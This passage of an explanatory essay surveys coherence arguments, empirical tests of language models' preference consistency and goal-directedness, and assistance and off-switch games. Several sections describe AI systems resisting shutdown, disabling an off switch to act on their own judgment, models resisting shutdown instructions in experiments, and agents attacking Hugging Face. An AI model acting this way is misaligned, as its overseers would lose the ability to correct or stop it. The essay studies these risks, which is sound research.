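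A likely explanation is that money pumps are rare. The exploiter has to know the victim's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. People exploit others with lies, threats or better information, and the axioms don't protect against any of these. An AI system with perfectly coherent preferences could still lose its money to someone who knew more about the stock market.

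Coherence also has drawbacks. Effort spent on it can't go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. A system that tracks the world in fine detail may be unable to compute choices that fit a single utility function exactly, though it could approximate them. A system with cyclic preferences might also avoid building a successor without the cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its successor prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original system's preferences.

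Bales therefore settles for a weaker claim, that these pressures push AI systems *toward* maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how close to the ideal any system will get.

### Any behavior maximizes something

Even if the pressures were strong enough to make an AI system act exactly as if it maximized expected utility, Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, we could infer nothing from that alone about what the system would do. For any system, we can define a utility function over complete histories of what it perceives and does. The function assigns 1 to a history if the system does in it exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 otherwise. The system always maximizes the expected value of this function, even if it only twitches.

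The trick works for the victims of money pumps too. In Bales's example, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Her preferences look cyclic, but she may value a banana more than an apple at one o'clock, a carrot more than a banana at two, and an apple more than a carrot at three. If so, each swap got her what she wanted and was worth the penny.

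This creates a dilemma for the coherence argument. If an outcome can include the time and everything that happened earlier, no series of trades proves that anyone has been exploited. If it can't, the argument needs a reason for leaving those details out. Gustafsson's reason, which he offers for people, is that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That may be a good rule for judging whether someone is rational, but we can't use it to predict what an AI system will care about.

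Yudkowsky thinks that Shah's objection misses how the argument works in practice. Almost any training environment that scores later results will penalize a system for going in cycles, even if someone could invent a utility function that justifies the behavior. Evolution likewise selected against this behavior in animals. This is a good reason to expect fewer cycles, but it depends on the fact that training scores results, which the axioms don't supply.

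In an example from the discussion of Shah's essay, students trade in a pretend stock market, but they only want prices to match their favorite funny numbers. They pass up easy profits, which isn't a mistake because they don't want the pretend money. Someone replied that such students would soon run out of money, and that traders who wanted money would then set the prices. That is true if there are any such traders, since a market takes money away from people who waste it. Training would have the same effect on an AI system only if it penalized the system for wasting the particular resource in question.

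Several people who accept Shah's logic still see a connection between coherence and goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it overlooks such a connection. The research group AI Impacts grants in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior. But its *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that pressure toward coherence still moves systems toward pursuing goals. "Force" is a fair word for this, since a force can be weak or opposed by other forces.

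### What a prediction of danger needs

Predicting what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility also requires some limit on what its utility function could be. Suppose one robot twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator, and another has the goal of twitching as many times as possible. Each maximizes some utility function, and for a while they may behave identically. But the first robot does nothing if it starts to break down, while the second has a reason to repair itself, collect spare parts and stop anyone from switching it off. An observer who knew only that both robots maximized expected utility couldn't tell which one would resist being switched off.

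The second robot is dangerous because its goal is simple, concerns results over a long period, and is never fully satisfied. Bales gives the example of a system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. As Bostrom argued, survival and resources are useful for a goal like that in almost any situation. The system's beliefs also have to be reasonably accurate, since a system that thought electricity was harmful to chess would behave very differently.

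There are reasons to expect some AI systems to acquire such goals. Simple goals may be easier to compute with, and training may favor simple solutions generally. Developers also increasingly train models on long tasks and score only the result, which rewards whatever planning leads to success. But these are claims about how people build AI, and testing them requires examining training and the systems it produces. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think expected utility theory is only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave. They recommend studying the systems' mechanisms and the economic or evolutionary pressures on them instead.

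The coherence argument therefore holds only under two conditions. If a system cares about results in the world, and something keeps penalizing it for wasting the resources it needs to achieve them, its choices will tend to become more like those of an expected-utility maximizer. Shah observes that it would be strange if the axioms implied more than this, because we could then deduce that a machine will try to take over the world from the fact that nobody can trick it out of its money.

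A system also isn't safe just because it doesn't maximize expected utility, as Thornley himself stresses. A machine could be unable to rank a thousand uses for a power station and still prefer every one of them to leaving the station under human control.

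## How far today's AI systems act like agents with a single goal

Russell gives a reason, independent of coherence, to expect AI systems to have goals. According to Hindustan Times, he said in November 2026 that the field has in effect been producing "imitation humans" since it turned to imitation around 2020. The people who wrote the training text wanted to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse, win votes and gain power. Russell thinks systems trained to imitate them will probably acquire the same objectives.

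If he is right, these systems will have many goals, some of them in conflict. Imitation is a reason to expect humanlike goals but not a single goal, because a model learns from huge numbers of people who disagree with one another. A group can lack a consistent ranking even when every member has one, as with the three people who ranked answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

Researchers have tested whether models make consistent choices, whether the outcomes they choose motivate them, and whether they pursue a goal competently. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone can rank 500 outcomes consistently in a survey and never act on that ranking, and a lawyer can skillfully pursue a client's goal that she doesn't share.

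### How a text predictor becomes an agent

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Training doesn't measure whether the predicted text would lead to good results. In a record of a chess game between beginners, for example, the best prediction is often a bad move. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models aren't optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers.

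Developers let a model act by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its input. The model reads the results and writes another command. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model using a score for how the whole attempt turned out.

Suppose a model has learned from programmers who tested their code before submitting it 30% of the time. A good predictor will do the same. Suppose also that 80% of attempts succeed with testing and 40% without, and that each success earns a reward of 1. If a single number θ controls how often the model tests, the simple policy-gradient method described earlier changes it by an average of

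α × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.084α

per attempt. The change is positive at any testing rate between 0% and 100%, so training keeps pushing the rate up, however few programmers tested their code. Pretraining teaches the model what people did, and reinforcement learning shifts it toward what worked.

### Do models make consistent choices?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B", then repeated each question with the options swapped.

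They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of one number. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

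The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model decided every pair by a coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Larger models assigned especially low utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to assign low utilities to outcomes that would give them coercive power.

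A forced choice can't reveal indifference or a preferential gap, because the model has to pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Khan and colleagues that added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The original answers may show only which country the model names when it has to name one.

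Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used a harder test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and prepared seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

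Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these series had no reversals. The models could identify the better version, since they picked it 97% of the time when given two side by side.

The 59.5% figure understates the models' consistency, because one small reversal anywhere in the six steps counts as a failure. If each step had the same independent chance of going right, that chance would be about 92%. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it gives the same answer to every version. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1%, but its choices showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of series, compared with an average of 77%.

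Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and raised the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the people who wrote their training text disagree. This fits the idea that models imitate many people at once.

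Models' numerical judgments are inconsistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $280, X is the better deal by $30. When asked how much cheaper Y would have to be for the traveler to have no preference, the model should therefore answer $30.

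The models' answers often failed to match in this way, even after Ford and colleagues averaged 15 responses to each question. They then found the single utility function that best fitted each set of answers. Its average error was still 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favored opposite offers depending on which of the two ways the question was asked.

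These answers concern someone else's preferences, so they reveal little about the models' own. People also contradict themselves about prices, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether models do so more than people. But a program that uses a model to choose flights for someone could book different flights depending on how the question is worded.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in particular cases. On average, GPT-4.1's chance of favoring a given principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases. Some of these differences could be reasonable. For example, one general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while one of the cases involves sacrificing two.

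Graham and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations with 175 clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obvious right answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers that take position k, the effective number of positions is

e^H, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

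Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 on a scale where complete agreement gives 1 and an even split between two positions gives 2. This is compatible with the results of Ajayi and colleagues, because Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions.

One version of GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure code, which makes models malicious in general. It averaged about 2.4 positions and, when asked who it was, described five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on biographical details that matched Hitler's, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Narrow training like this can evidently produce malicious answers without a stable malicious character.

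### Do models work for the outcomes they prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, so this still tests choices.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in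 one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome the model had been offered.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome | less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| request for effort | no such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist, translator and so on | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
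| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since a plain request for effort improved it. They also responded to some consequences, since harmful ones made their work worse.

The incentives may have been weak. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the sponsor would save lives, and only the religion, nationality or species of those saved varied, so even a less preferred outcome was a good one. But offering a preferred outcome did no better than offering none. The seven models also didn't include the most capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

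The experiment shows that a consistent ranking is poor evidence of what a model will work for. An argument from fitted utilities to power-seeking therefore needs separate evidence that the model acts on those utilities. The experiment doesn't rule out that these models have goals, since a conscientious translator also does equally careful work for any charity.

### How to measure goal-directedness

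Shah pointed out that every system maximizes some utility function if we can choose the function after seeing how the system behaves. A useful measure of goal-directedness therefore has to restrict which goals count.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider only goals that reward a few states or moves. They generated some policies by optimizing such goals and others at random, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. A policy's goal-directedness is the odds the classifier gives that it came from optimization, so an 80% chance gives a score of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small artificial worlds, policies that reached more states and were less likely to stay in place scored higher, which fits Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open. The method is much harder to apply to language models. In experiments on Llama 2, the classifier could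 only identify which kind of training a model had received.

A simpler approach is to give the model a goal and see whether it does its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a slight error each time. Two random blocks average 15 cm in total. Suppose a separate test of measuring shows that the model could average 17.4 cm if it measured as well as it can, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if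 it makes full use of the ability it has.

In the spring of 2025, most of the eight models tested scored below 1. Models commonly took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling models to try harder helped only somewhat. These models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but those often made up the results of their own actions.

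Unlike a simple success rate, this measure separates effort from ability. But because the researchers supply the goal, it can't detect one that the model already has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests behavior in altered environments and also examines what the model represents internally, which behavior alone can't reveal.

### Do models make the same mistakes each time?

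A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that common fears about misaligned AI assume a superintelligent machine will be extremely coherent, even though people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" of conflicting aims.

Hägele and colleagues tested this idea by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, a tendency to go wrong in one particular way, and variance, which comes from doing different things on different attempts:

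error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, Graham and colleagues give a good approximation. Let g be the share of answers that are correct and m the share that match the model's most common answer. Apart from a shared factor, the error is 1 − g, the bias² term is m − g and the variance is 1 − m. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, choosing the correct option three times, one wrong option six times and another wrong option once. The error is 0.7, of which 0.3 is bias² and 0.4 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

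Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but sometimes less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

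The results about model size are the weakest. Graham and colleagues show that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model gets better.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 6 correct | 9 correct |
| Question 2 | the same wrong answer every time | 9 correct |
| Wrong answers in total | 14 | 2 |
| Answers that differ from the model's usual one | 4 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 4/14 = 29% | 2/2 = 100% |

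The larger model changes its answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because it no longer makes consistent mistakes. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. By these measures, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, even on hard questions.

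The result about longer reasoning holds up better. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent, so a fall in the number of errors can't explain the difference. Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, though, because most models became slightly more consistent when given a larger reasoning budget. A model that reasons for unusually long may be struggling, and a longer argument can make more answers look plausible.

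Another objection is that error-incoherence measures only how errors divide between bias and variance, not how many there are or how much harm they do. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias, which would count as highly incoherent although it almost never failed. One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

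Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear correct answers, and they didn't think these tasks involved seriously misspecified objectives. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting error would come to dominate as models improve. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is an example of this kind of error, since it makes no random mistakes. They did the research in the summer of 2025 on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which later models have far surpassed.

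### Sustained pursuit of a goal

The strongest evidence that newer models can pursue a goal is the length of the tasks they complete. Even METR's lowest estimate of this length for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. Random errors add up over a long task, so a model that finishes long tasks must either make very few serious mistakes or notice and fix them. For example, if a task takes 500 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that succeeds half the time can leave a mistake uncorrected no more than about once in 720 steps.

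A model can pursue a goal for hours without having the same goal in every task. In most long tasks, a user or a test supplies the goal, and the model gets a different one next time. Trhlik and colleagues, cited by Graham and colleagues, found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also did not act as if they cared only about their own scores.

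Current models therefore resemble the lawyer more than an agent with one utility function for every situation. This weakens predictions that depend on a permanent goal, such as a machine that behaves well for years while it waits for a chance to act. It weakens the argument about instrumental goals less, because staying on and gathering resources can also help with a temporary goal. An agent with a ten-step task gains little from either, but one that has to run a business for a year could benefit from both throughout, whether or not its answers to a questionnaire fit a utility function.

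## Agents that are uncertain about their objective

An agent that has to run a business for a year has a reason to resist shutdown if it is certain of its goal. If it is uncertain, it could take an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing the wrong thing, and allowing the shutdown could then help it do its job. Russell's proposal for safer AI builds on this possibility. His machine is still a rational agent that maximizes expected utility, but its objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know at the start.

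### The three principles

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) contains three principles for designing such machines, which Quanta Magazine lists:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine doesn't know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from how people behave.

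Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behavior. He thinks it is reasonable to define intelligence in people as pursuing their own objectives, but wrong to apply that definition to machines, as the standard model does, because machines should pursue human objectives. The standard model is a special case of Russell's model, for tasks where people can correctly specify everything relevant.

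Uncertainty about the objective affects how a machine should act only if the machine can learn more about the objective. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. A machine that can learn nothing more should behave exactly as if it knew the action was worth 2. Russell points out that using the average fails when the machine can get more evidence. By watching the person or asking her, the machine may find out which value is the true one, and the average doesn't include the benefit of finding out.

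### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical form, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and the game consists of:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- T(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ), the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s, the person's action aₕ and the machine's action aᵣ
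- Θ, a set of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the person's
- R(s, aₕ, aᵣ; θ), a reward that both players receive
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and preference, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Only the person knows θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the players share one reward, the person benefits from teaching and the machine benefits from learning, even though neither teaching nor learning is rewarded separately.

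Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that Russell proposed in 1998, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. If a machine learns this way that a person wants coffee every morning, it should bring her coffee, not start to want coffee for itself. An assistance game gives the machine this goal by making its reward always the same as the person's.

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as she would if no machine were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. She would do better to explain the steps and point out where she keeps the spare coffee.

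Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a person needs office supplies. She makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine starts out thinking that any θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that sees this and assumes she is ignoring it would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the machine concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the items the machine makes.

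### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the machine three choices. It can act immediately, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits and the person judges correctly, she switches it off whenever the action would do harm, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine should therefore wait.

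Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value, U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. They prove that if she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for an agent that can look at the result of a gamble before deciding whether to take it.

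The machine has this incentive only because her decision gives it information about whether the action is good. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting for her would be worth half as much as acting. The machine therefore has a reason to protect itself against lightning, which strikes whether or not the action is good, but not against a competent person.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

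0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

With an error rate of 40%, this comes to 2, so waiting is no better than acting. The more confident the machine is, the lower the error rate needed to remove its incentive to wait.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
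| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In each row, the machine should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine would be if it went ahead.

This is a little too pessimistic, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/k)), where U is the action's value to the person and a larger k means more mistakes. Quanta Magazine describes a machine deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room, whose value to the guest could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average, and asking a guest who never errs is worth 18. With k at 10, the guest would approve a room worth −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2% of the time. Asking her is still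 worth about 16.5.

Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to people. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine much more capable than people might judge every adult to be as unfit to switch it off as the toddler is.

Asking can also take time or effort. If asking lowers the payoff by 1 unit, the machine that is 95% sure should act without asking, even if the person is never wrong. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when asking lowers the payoff at all, a machine with no uncertainty never defers. They also simulated machines that learned a person's utilities from 30 error-prone choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred, and they conclude that even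 a rough measure of uncertainty is better than none.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the machine does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, especially when it has many to choose from.

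### Deference fades as the machine learns

Even with a person who never errs, the machine's incentive to wait falls from 4 to 0.1 between the top and bottom rows of the table. A machine that had learned everything it could about her preferences might have no incentive to wait. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a machine able to learn about her preferences in other ways might disable the switch first, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

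One reply is that a machine that has learned someone's preferences correctly doesn't need correcting, since it will do what she wants. It may even have a reason to keep asking, because she could know a fact about the world that it doesn't. This is a good reply if the machine's confidence is justified. But people most need the off switch when the machine is confidently mistaken, and a machine that is 99% sure has equally little reason to wait or to leave the switch alone whether it is right or wrong.

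### Wrong starting beliefs

A machine can become confidently mistaken if its programmers give it the wrong starting beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes situations in which errors in the machine's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmers overlook the possibility that an action is harmful, so the machine gives that possibility a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, so if a person tries to switch the machine off to stop the action, the machine can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

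The problem can also arise when the machine does consider the right possibility. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Once two blocks are in place, the third must go at the side to make shape A, but can go at the side or on top to make shape B. The person wants A, but suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants B.

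She puts a block at the side. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. Its probability for A rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still considers B more likely, so it places the last block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had put her block on top. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, neither of her moves can stop it from building the wrong shape.

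Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses her moves to inform it. The robot can then infer that someone who wanted B would put the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. They prove that in one class of games, a single move is then enough for the robot to identify her goal, whatever it believed at the start. But a person who wanted B and wasn't thinking about the robot might put a block at the side and get A. They reply that she would still have more control over the result than with a robot that hardly responds to her.

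Assistance games also usually assume that both players know the machine's starting beliefs, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls unlikely in real applications. Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on fewer assumptions. For example, engineers might be able to verify one small module even if they can't verify everything the machine assumes about people.

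Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over any task. This violates the continuity axiom, since no benefit could compensate for even a tiny chance of disobeying. Some language models do not give the instruction this priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Schlatter and others told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models resisted shutdown more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

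### What behavior doesn't reveal

Under the third principle, behavior is the source of information about preferences, but behavior also reflects mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses because of a bad move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose.

To avoid this, the machine has to separate her preferences from her errors, but many combinations of the two fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that choosing the simplest combination isn't enough to find the true one, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple. One such explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes.

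The machine therefore needs assumptions about how people think that don't come from watching their choices. Russell accepts this and says that a machine must take people's actual mental processes into account. People share many of these processes, so psychologists can study them, and a person can also explain that a move was a mistake. This makes the problem easier than the general argument suggests, but designers may get these additional assumptions wrong.

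Some choices don't reflect a settled preference. Someone who can't rank a military career against the priesthood, but has to pick one, may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences, which gives the machine less reason to defer to that person. They recommend letting people answer that they can't choose, and representing a person by several utility functions instead of one.

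*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a broader objection, that the machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes that she has one. If she doesn't, more evidence will only lead the machine to the utility function that fits the evidence best, which will still be wrong. Some critics go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target.

People's preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine built in 2022 should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those she will have in 2035, or some average of the two. He also warns that a machine could gradually change what people want to make them easier to satisfy. According to Quanta Magazine, he suggests that machines should also learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable.

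### Conflicts between people

The basic game has only one person. Suppose Ana holds the switch, and the machine is considering an action that would make her worse off by 5 and her neighbor better off by 50. Ana would switch it off. A machine that predicted this and maximized their total benefit would have a reason to act before she could reach the switch, even if she were never wrong about her own interests. So the result that a machine should defer to a competent person depends on that person wanting what the machine maximizes.

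The example also assumes that Ana's 5 and her neighbor's 50 are on the same scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide. Russell lists this comparison as an open problem, along with what to do about people who want to harm others or who mainly want to have more than others do. He told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. That may be sensible, but the programmers would then be deciding part of the objective themselves, which his proposal was meant to avoid.

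### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has some code for the job and knows only which version the code is for. The four combinations of operating system and code versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

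| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has version 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person is better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

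Communication can remove the need for this. If the assistant could tell her which version the code was for, she could approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited message, makes the assistant defer less often.

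*Human Control* (2023) similarly proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should, under four conditions. One is that the agent knows everything the person has observed, and another is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Both are hard to guarantee outside a formal model. In practice, an observer might also be unable to tell an assistant that is right to act without permission from one that does so because its beliefs are wrong.

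### From small games to Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies even when each player acts only once per round. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the players earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless some problems that computer scientists believe are hard turn out to be easy.

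The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. It allows her preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up guarantees to tackle a much larger game. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

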